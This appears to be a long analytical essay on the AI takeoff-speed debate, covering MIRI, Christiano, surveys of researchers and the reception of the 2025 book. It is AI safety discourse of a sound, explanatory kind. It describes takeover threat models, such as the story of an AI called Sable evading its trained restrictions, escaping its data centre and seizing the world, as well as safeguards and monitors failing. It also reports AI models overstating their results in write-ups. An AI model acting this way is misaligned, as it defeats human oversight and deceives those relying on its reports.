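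The replies generally distinguished Yudkowsky's argument from his tone, so there is less sign in them of the tone being an excuse to ignore the argument. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumed for the sake of discussion that humanity was very likely doomed and that maximising the log odds of survival was right. It objected only to the mindset, as demotivating and depressing. (In card games, "outs" are the few draws that could still win a losing game.) *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky* took the opposite view. It described Christiano's views as closer to the poster's own than anything else they had read on the subject, but praised the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's list for drawing attention to something important. The poster's only regret was that the piece attracting the most attention was not the one they agreed with. Christiano objected to both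 the argument about speed and Yudkowsky's confidence, and gave separate reasons for each.

### Readers who met the case for the first time

For some people, the debate began in 2022. According to lc, the essays by Yudkowsky and Christiano probably mattered more to young people outside the San Francisco Bay Area than older members of the community would expect. Most of the internet rationalists lc knew had thought of LessWrong as a place for fans of Yudkowsky's older essays on reasoning, and they did not see all the arguments for doom in one place until 2022. Yudkowsky also announced that year, for the first time in many years, how much more pessimistic he had become. This is one person's recollection, but it describes interested readers who had missed MIRI's case while its leaders prioritized other work.

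Those readers could now compare short statements of both sides, which teachers in early 2021 had not been able to assign. The MATS programme's strategy curriculum of March 2024 linked to Christiano's reply. A LessWrong reviewer valued the reply as a clear reference point, and thought that most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky when the essays appeared, and still were. A DeepMind respondent thought that Yudkowsky's list added little to what already existed, except that it "shocks people into action". The posts probably made Yudkowsky's pessimism harder to ignore, but the replies contain little sign that the posts persuaded anyone who already had a settled view of takeoff.

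When lc reread both essays in 2026, they came away with a distinctly more negative opinion of Yudkowsky's perspective than they had expected. They still agreed with most of the list, but they thought Christiano had predicted the course of AI much better. For example, he had expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects alongside people. In lc's judgement, the fast gains of point 15 had not arrived by April 2026, even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. Yudkowsky might answer that his claim concerns more powerful systems, but lc complained that much of the argument depends on words such as "powerful", which don't tell readers when to expect the change.

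Another person in the discussion agreed that Christiano was ahead but thought the gap was not huge. This person reported that in a recent conversation, Christiano had apparently given only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, down from about 70%. If the report is accurate, the leading defender of slow takeoff had come to consider a fast one more likely than not.

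## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' views

Christiano reportedly changed his mind, but the average opinion of a field can shift a lot without anyone doing so. Suppose that in 2018 a field has 50 researchers, and 20 of them (40%) expect a fast takeoff. By 2022 all 50 hold the same views, but 250 newcomers have joined, and only 25 of them expect a fast takeoff. The share has fallen to 45 out of 300, or 15%.

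If nobody leaves and newcomers keep the views they arrive with, the fall is the sum of two effects. The persuasion effect is the change in the share of original members who hold the view, multiplied by their fraction of the enlarged field. The composition effect is the gap between the newcomers' share and the original members' starting share, multiplied by the newcomers' fraction of the field. In this example, the original members have not changed their views, so persuasion accounts for none of the fall. The newcomers' share is 30 points lower and they make up five sixths of the field, so composition accounts for all 25 points.

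A single survey in 2022 would reveal very little of this. If five of the original 20 believers had changed their minds, the share would be 13.3% instead of 15%, a difference a survey could easily miss. The share would also be 15% if the newcomers had arrived with the same opinions as everyone else, making 120 believers out of 300, and 75 of the 120 had then changed their minds.

The 225 newcomers who don't expect a fast takeoff may have read both sides before they joined, so a change in composition doesn't mean that newcomers are ignorant. Someone would have to ask them what they had read to find out whether they had stopped hearing one side.

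### People who lowered their estimates

The best evidence that individuals changed their minds comes from a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020. Of these, 75 replied (56%). *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 discussion of the results, contrasts this survey with earlier ones of AI experts in general, in which people who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

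Clarke and his colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. An influx of newcomers can't explain this result, because respondents were comparing their present views with their own earlier ones.

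It is less clear what they had changed their minds about. The scenario combines speed, the dominance of one system and hostile goals, and a respondent might have come to doubt any of these. The probabilities also had to share a fixed total, and most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who knew of only this scenario in 2015 might have given it 60%, then cut it to 20% after reading about the others, without becoming any less confident of a fast takeoff. The surveyors pointed out this possibility.

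Respondents had not settled on a replacement either. The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and it was 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI.

When newcomers lower the average estimate in a field, people who were already there can lower theirs too. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, but they give equal weight to the average opinion in the field. If newcomers bring that average down from 40% to 15%, the researcher's overall estimate falls from 25% to 12.5%. They would truthfully report a lower estimate without having seen any new argument or evidence about AI itself.

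Rohin Shah's 2019 interview is unusually useful because AI Impacts recorded that he gave his 90% chance of avoiding extinction before taking other researchers' opinions into account. The expectation of gradual takeoff behind that estimate was apparently his own view. SoerenMind, by contrast, had kept some belief in fast takeoff only because knowledgeable people held it. A survey that collected a single number from each of them would mix these two kinds of opinion.

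Few people have said publicly what changed their minds. Shlegeris did not name the argument that persuaded him, and one reader of Christiano's 2018 essay credited the section on chimpanzees. Christiano himself said in advance how far an AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would move him towards expecting a hard takeoff. His later reported estimate moved further in that direction than he had said it would, so something else probably influenced him too.

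### The optimists of 2019

AI Impacts interviewed Shah, Christiano, Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave for a small series (Bergal, 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). All five seemed to expect a takeoff without discontinuities, which is unsurprising because they were chosen for their optimism. There was also no baseline to compare them with. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a forum post about the interview, called his 90% estimate unusually high, but a commenter questioned whether it was unusual among people working full-time on AI safety.

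Hanson, who had argued against the scenario of a very fast, concentrated takeoff for over a decade, said that over time more people seemed to have "distanced themselves" from it. He also complained that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with their most thoughtful critics once they had funding and recognition. Hanson's opposition to the scenario may have made him quick to notice people abandoning it, but he had also followed the debate for longer than almost anyone.

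Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, but it bothered him that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions. Christiano said that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's intuitions about the difficulty of the problem or even understood where they came from. He added that most people in the effective altruism community who had tried hard to understand those intuitions had failed.

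Christiano's remark counts against a simple version of the idea that people stopped hearing MIRI's case, because some of them had looked for it and still could not follow it. More essays from MIRI might have helped, but these readers needed a clearer explanation more than a reminder that the view existed.

### Surveys of risk

Most surveys of the field are about how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers are easy to mistake for opinions about takeoff. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and to some who had recently left OpenAI; 44 (about 38%) replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because AI systems had not done what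 the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%.

Neither question is about takeoff speed, so someone could answer 90% to both while expecting takeoff to last twenty years. Most of the DeepMind team's 2022 ratings are also compatible with a slow takeoff.

The survey shows how much one organisation can affect an average. Figures posted in the comments on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* put the mean answer to the second question at 80% for MIRI's staff and 27.8% for people who named another employer. Only five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, but they raised the group's mean to about 37%. If there had been 220 people from other employers instead of 22, with the same mean answer, and still five from MIRI, the group's mean would have been 29% without anyone becoming more optimistic.

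In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question in his 2021 survey. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) from those organisations who did technical or strategic research answered that question with more than 10%. He thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field since 2017. But nobody had asked the researchers in 2017, so his prediction may have been too high from the start.

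Comparing surveys run by different people is also unreliable. Clarke and his colleagues also asked about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including war and misuse, and the median answer was 10%. Nine months later, Bensinger asked only about existential catastrophe from AI that does not do what its deployers intend, and the median answer was 30%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the two surveys cannot both describe the same population accurately.

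MIRI's larger presence in Bensinger's survey explains only part of this difference, since the median among people who named another employer was still 26%. Wording may explain more. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal, while Bensinger asked for a number. The roughly threefold gap between the surveys, which were less than a year apart, is therefore poor evidence that the field's fear of AI changed.

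### Interviews about speed

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. They were asked to reason from their own picture of the world instead of deferring to others. Four thought a hard takeoff was likely, in which AI able to do AI research would lead to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. One thought it unlikely. The subject did not come up in every interview, so the other twelve did not necessarily disagree with either view.

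The four had different speeds in mind. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having superhuman AI systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy, expected it to take several months to a couple of years. Krueger, Cotra and Evan Hubinger all saw the point at which AI could do AI research as a critical threshold.

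The four-to-one split shows that belief in fast takeoff had survived among prominent people outside MIRI. Nobody from MIRI took part, because the staff the interviewer approached were unavailable. Five opinions from a deliberately varied group can't establish what most researchers think.

Participants also knew the older arguments. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments such as those in Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These were mostly senior people, so we can't tell from their answers what newcomers had read. Four participants thought that many people in AI safety were too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, instead of thinking for themselves. One suspected that many were deferring without realising it.

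A larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), included researchers outside the safety community. Of the 182 AI researchers invited to an interview in August and September 2025, 25 accepted (14%). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

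Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants also said their colleagues tended to think as they did. One said company leaders encouraged staff to discuss these possibilities, whereas people in universities worried that the subject would cost them funding. If this is typical, the average opinion among AI researchers will depend partly on how many work for companies, independently of any arguments they hear.

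This study is more relevant to takeoff than a survey of risk is, but it doesn't measure how fast people expect takeoff to be. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually continues without human help, and someone could expect that process to take a decade. Nor is the number of sceptical transcripts, 16, a count of people who expect slow takeoff, since a person can mention an obstacle and still think AI will probably overcome it.

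Two smaller studies asked more exact questions about acceleration. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five current or former employees of AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each worker, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This would provide 900 times as much thinking, while computing power for experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate. The scenario isolates one of the main disagreements in the takeoff debate, which is whether extra intelligence helps much if experiments remain slow. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten people with strong general forecasting records to predict how much progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Both studies are far too small to show the average view in the field.

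In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields answered another survey, on risk and timelines. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the organiser concluded that the leaders had a wide range of views. The survey has a better sample of influential people than most, but their AGI timelines do not show what they expect to happen after AGI arrives.

### Did scaling persuade people?

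The main alternative explanation for the decline of fast-takeoff views is that people changed their minds because of how AI developed. Language models improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data, and many measures of their performance rose fairly steadily. People who had imagined a small team discovering the key insight behind intelligence instead saw large companies spend billions of dollars on a known method.

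Some of the interviews support this. Of the 17 participants in *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to current language models, and four expected something quite different. Jamie Bernardi, one of the participants, said that the field had originally imagined an agent that reasoned its way to general intelligence from first principles, while the power of actual systems came from huge amounts of training data. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people talk about self-improvement as though somebody will one day try it and get it working. The researcher said it seemed "much more gradual" and was already happening.

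This explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because at least part of the change came before scaling had produced its most impressive results. Hanson said in 2019 that people were distancing themselves from the fast scenario. Clarke and his colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimates for it by August 2020, only a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The 2018 essays and MIRI's silence fit the timing better. Scaling could still explain why people who moved towards slow takeoff stayed there, or why others joined them after 2020.

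The same progress can also suggest a fast takeoff. GPT-1 appeared in 2018 with about 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In those two years, models went from needing extra training for each task to writing passable articles on request. If two years of scaling could do that, AI might need only another year or two to go from the level of an ordinary human mind to that of an exceptional one, and it would keep improving after that. This could happen without a missing insight or a break in any trend. Steady scaling is decent evidence against a discontinuity, but much weaker evidence against a short takeoff.

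One company researcher in Field and colleagues' study combined the two readings. This person suggested tracking how long a task AI can complete by itself, and guessed that about five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, or a working week. That implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter. This trend is smooth and predictable, but the researcher also believed in a "bootstrapping level", beyond which AI could judge its own answers well enough that human time would no longer limit progress.

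Daniel Filan, another participant in *Big Picture AI Safety*, gave a reason to distrust both readings. He said that not long ago many people expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough, and that the field might be making the same mistake with language models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off as AI did more of the research. It warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works. The same steady gains can therefore make researchers on both sides more confident in their views.

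### A survey that could separate the explanations

To tell whether researchers changed their minds or the field's membership changed, surveys have to ask the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel that was asked in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large an impact AI would have by 2040. The panel's expectations rose in about nine months. A similar panel on takeoff that reported results separately for continuing members and newcomers would supply the numbers needed for the sum at the start of this section. It would also have to follow people who left the field, since the average would otherwise omit anyone who quit in despair after 2022.

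The questions would need precise wording. In the comments on *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah wrote that "slow takeoff" had no agreed meaning. He guessed that most listeners would think of a rise lasting centuries, which was usually not what he meant. A surveyor could avoid the phrase by asking how many months will pass between two specified levels of AI ability, or by using Christiano's test based on world output. Respondents could give one answer based on their own reasoning and another that takes their colleagues' views into account.

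Such a panel would show who changed their mind but not whether the missing arguments mattered. To test that, a surveyor could give half the participants the best available case for fast takeoff and the other half something unrelated, then compare how far each group's views moved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a simpler version of this method, in which an audience at Harvard University gave its opinions on AI risk before and after an event. The audience was not typical of AI researchers, as its mean estimate of the risk beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Rafael Harth's poll of people who had read Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano also used an unrepresentative group. Choosing at random who reads the argument would make the comparison within the group fair, but the results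 would apply to the field only if the group resembled it.

No later survey can fully recover what researchers thought in 2018. Researchers could report what they remember believing, as they did for Clarke and his colleagues, but someone who now finds slow takeoff obvious may not remember how seriously they once took fast takeoff.

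## MIRI's return to public argument and the reception of its 2025 book

In 2023 MIRI began to argue its case in public again. The replies to its new work brought out a disagreement about takeoff, as one would expect if MIRI's years of silence had hidden one. But the argument had changed by then. MIRI now denied that its case depended on speed, while many people outside MIRI had come to expect AI to advance very fast.

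### A campaign aimed at the public

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. By MIRI's account, the article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week, and the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. MIRI's leaders had also become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. They therefore put policy and communication ahead of research, reversing the priorities of 2018.

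In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It hoped to reach policymakers, their advisers and the general public, mostly with introductory material. It also wanted to keep talking to technical people, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. The plan included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. MIRI was also looking for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, because his time and energy were already limiting what it could do.

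Few policymakers had been waiting for a reply to Christiano or had any reason to care about the takeoff debate, so MIRI could sensibly leave it out of an introduction. But researchers who knew the debate also read the new material. One critic commenting on the plan tried to reconstruct MIRI's argument and listed a rapid "foom" as its second step, though the critic expected MIRI to object to the details.

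### What the book assumes about speed

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should therefore stop the race to build one. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier found only two sentences about fast takeoff in the book, both in the introduction.

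In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Rob Bensinger agreed that nobody can be certain AI progress will be fast or uneven, but said the book doesn't discuss this because it has little bearing on the thesis. He argued that slower progress would help only as much as giving an alchemist ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable. Its developers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique called parallel scaling. Sable finds a way around the restrictions they trained into it, escapes from its data centre and takes over the world within months. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), pointed out that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens in the story until Sable already controls the planet. The authors wrote it this way to show that their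 argument does not need an intelligence explosion. Bensinger called the story a soft takeoff, because AI gets stuck at around human level, but he thought new feedback loops could bring a totally different rate of progress.

The book therefore doesn't assume that takeoff will last days, or any other particular length of time. It also doesn't assume that one AI will dominate. The authors say they could have told the story with thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. They do assume that AI will at some point become able to defeat humanity, and that nobody will be able to correct a mistake after that. Yudkowsky made the same assumption in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote of the "first critical try".

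Collier still saw a jump in the story, writing in a comment on Harms's post that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter answered that earlier versions of Sable had probably had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them, and that the technical advances in the story resembled those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Bensinger said the authors had modelled the overnight run on o3, an OpenAI system that had recently done much better than its predecessors on a reasoning test. Large gains in ability do seem to be normal in AI progress, but this doesn't show that a desire to escape will come with them.

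### Whether the conclusion needs a sudden leap

Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she disagreed. He and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier replied that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will get more than one shot, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous one. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares could be so sure of failure only if they believed that researchers can learn nothing about a superintelligence from present systems. A sudden leap would be a reason to believe that, but the book does not argue for one.

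Bensinger answered with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup, and tests run before then are a poor guide to what the general will do once he can stage one. Harms added that experience can be useful without providing a second chance. Engineers who had to deflect an asteroid would benefit from having built many spacecraft, but if they had discovered the asteroid late, they would still get only one attempt.

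These replies show that gradual progress does not remove the final test, but they don't show that people will fail it. Collier made a similar point in her reply to Harms. She admitted that she had been wrong, in an earlier version of her review, to treat the whole book as resting on "foom", but still thought its argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She would have accepted the claim that everyone might die, but objected that the book tries to prove that everyone certainly will and that no current plan could prevent it.

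She also doubted that an AI becomes able to take over the world at one particular level of intelligence. The biologists she had asked were very sceptical that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow real-world experiments. AI might therefore surpass human experts for a long time without being able to seize control, and how people and other AI systems responded during that time could decide the outcome.

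Collier is right that certainty needs a further argument. Without a sudden leap, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that people will learn too little on the way, however long it takes. MIRI's argument for this, as Bensinger wrote, is that companies abandon their safety promises when these become inconvenient, and that they cover up each failure with a shallow fix without understanding its cause. Someone who accepts this can be very pessimistic about a takeoff that lasts ten years. But the argument is mainly about how companies behave and how hard alignment is, and it does not cover how quickly AI will improve.

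Other reviewers thought the omission mattered less. According to Collier, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, although they were much less certain of its main premise than its authors were. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz thought Collier was arguing against a claim the book does not make, since it explicitly does not depend on "foom". Collier argued against this general attitude in her review, on the grounds that different accounts of how AI might take over call for different policies, and that the book's proposal to monitor anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips follows from a very specific account.

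Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI for Redwood Research and come to expect slow takeoffs, also reviewed the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called its first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience. But he argued that even if a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, the first one may arrive after people have used powerful AI for years and have much more experience of its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that these changes will not save anyone, and Shlegeris complained that they say almost nothing about why.

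He also recalled arguing, about five years before the review, that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one. He started to change his mind about takeoff speeds soon afterwards. While he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he had believed they were making the same argument, but he now thought he might have misunderstood them. If so, MIRI's position was unclear even to someone who taught newcomers about AI risk on its behalf.

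### The dispute over *The Problem*

MIRI had made stronger claims about speed in *The Problem*, a shorter introduction that it posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. *The Problem* says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because an AI could improve itself in a feedback loop, and that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Its main example is Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The introduction also warns that many alignment problems will appear only in powerful systems, when developers will have little time to try again.

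Critics on LessWrong objected to a sentence in the essay *The Problem* claiming that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards. One critic replied that this had been false for chess, mathematics, essays and computer code, among other things. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic. The critics thought the claim mattered because takeoff speed was a major reason they disagreed with MIRI about what to do. One of them estimated that three years with AI near human level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

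One of the essay's contributors replied that most of its points fit a fast takeoff better but also hold in a slow one. The difference, they added, had so far not changed what they thought people should do. Shlegeris compared this to warning Americans of an invasion on the east coast when the enemy might just as easily land on the west coast. A larger army might be the remedy in both cases, but the warning would still mislead people and make the argument harder for them to judge.

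Yudkowsky argued by analogy that if a city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down, the citizens have to rely on what they learned while it was small, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Shlegeris agreed that the situations before and after that point differ, but not that the lessons will probably fail, since machines built in America usually work in Australia. He also saw no reason why an AI should start plotting against people just when it becomes able to defeat them. If it starts much earlier, researchers can study the problem in weak systems, and if it starts much later, they will have very capable AI that is still willing to help.

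Speed matters to Shlegeris's argument because AI might cross a large gap in ability between the two levels in only weeks. Yudkowsky thought researchers would fail even if progress were gradual. He imagined two dozen things changing as AI became dangerous, six of which researchers would fail to foresee. Those six changes would cause a third of their safeguards to fail, and everyone would die.

His conclusion depends on whether people need every safeguard to work. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. All six work only about 9% of the time, but at least one works more than 99% of the time. Another commenter argued that one reliable monitor might be enough to catch a hostile AI. Real safeguards probably would not fail independently, since an AI that can evade one may be able to evade others in the same way. Yudkowsky and his critics could have had this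 disagreement about how safeguards fail without mentioning takeoff.

The critics did not predict a slow takeoff either. One explained that "takeoff isn't that fast" meant at least six months to a year in which AI was very helpful for safety research. A takeoff of that length would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who works at Forethought, is another example. He was disappointed by the book and thought its arguments were weaker than they should have been. Bensinger thought MacAskill believed that AI systems doing AI research would not speed up progress very much. MacAskill replied that he expected "massive acceleration" and considered it the key challenge. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year, and he gave a much larger intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance. He disagreed with MIRI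 much more about what would follow than about speed. He put the risk from AI at 1–10%, whereas MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively.

### How automated research could be fast without a jump

MacAskill bases his forecast on a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research help produce better systems, which can then do more of the research. This loop can speed up progress enormously without any single large breakthrough, and it became central to discussions of takeoff in 2025 and 2026.

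If AI did its part of the research almost instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, automating half the work would make research twice as fast, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times. A steady rise in the automated share would therefore speed up research modestly for years, then enormously as the share approached 100%.

After that, the speed depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought studies the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives the acceleration without new chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far produces a certain number of doublings in efficiency, and the first of these efficiency doublings takes six months. The table shows how long it would take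 to double efficiency ten times, roughly a thousandfold gain.

| Doublings in efficiency per doubling of research | Time for each new doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the one before | About 500 years |
| 1 | Always six months | 5 years |
| 2 | About 71% as long as the one before | Just under 20 months |

Every step is the same size in all three cases, so even the fastest one contains no jump. This is the kind of quantitative model that AI Impacts asked for in 2018, but it implies very fast growth only if the number in the first column is above one. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which would not double just because the number of AI researchers did. Forethought has argued that progress could be very rapid even without this feedback loop, and that once AI can replace human researchers, it could fit a century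 of technological development into a decade.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, made the idea much better known. Collier and Harms each used it to support their own side. Collier emphasised that its several competing AIs gain ability over years, giving people many chances to notice the danger. Harms emphasised that it reaches an uncontrollable intelligence explosion just by extending existing trends. Both descriptions are accurate, and they are compatible because a process can give warning for years and still become too fast to stop. Kokotajlo had been closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano in 2021, so the scenario is not entirely separate from the older debate, but readers don't have to accept MIRI's arguments to follow it.

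By 2026 people inside the leading companies were treating this kind of acceleration as a practical problem. That July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his ideas was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

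Such a wait would limit developers to about four to six large steps a year, however capable their models became. It would make hardly any difference to a takeoff lasting decades, so Amodei evidently takes a much shorter one seriously. But he opposes a general halt, which MIRI thinks is the only thing that would help.

### What AI could contribute to research by late 2026

AI agents were doing a substantial amount of research by late 2026, but they were not yet good at the most important parts. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Even if AI could instantly do 46% of all research,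 research would be only about 1.9 times as fast. Researchers also probably don't give AI the tasks they expect it to fail.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions,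 but the original authors rejected both results.

These tests are decent evidence that AI could not yet run the whole loop by itself, but weaker evidence about how long that will last, since the success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months. If the human share of research shrinks steadily, the overall pace will not rise steeply until AI can also do the parts it failed in these tests.

### How this differs from MIRI's older picture

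The loop is an old idea, which Yudkowsky called recursivity in 2008. But in the classic "foom" scenario, one small team needed very little computing power. In the newer scenario, large companies spend enormous sums on known methods, and thousands of AI agents run experiments on expensive chips. Outsiders can watch much of this, and several companies may go through it at about the same time.

The newer forecast draws at least as much on Christiano, who had expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. The agents at OpenAI were a mediocre version of the self-improving AI that he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about, so events have supported Christiano on this point.

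In the renewed argument, Yudkowsky, Collier and Shlegeris still disagreed about whether lessons from weak AI will carry over to dangerous AI, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had in 2022. The growing fear of automated research was largely new, and came mostly from watching AI do more research. AI's growing role in research is new evidence for a short takeoff, but not for the single team or the missing insight in MIRI's older picture.

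The new forecast is also hard to classify as slow or fast takeoff. If laboratories automated their research within two years, the world economy might not have time for the four-year doubling that Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires. A researcher who expects this could believe that AI will improve gradually, without sudden leaps, and still expect a fast takeoff as measured by world output.
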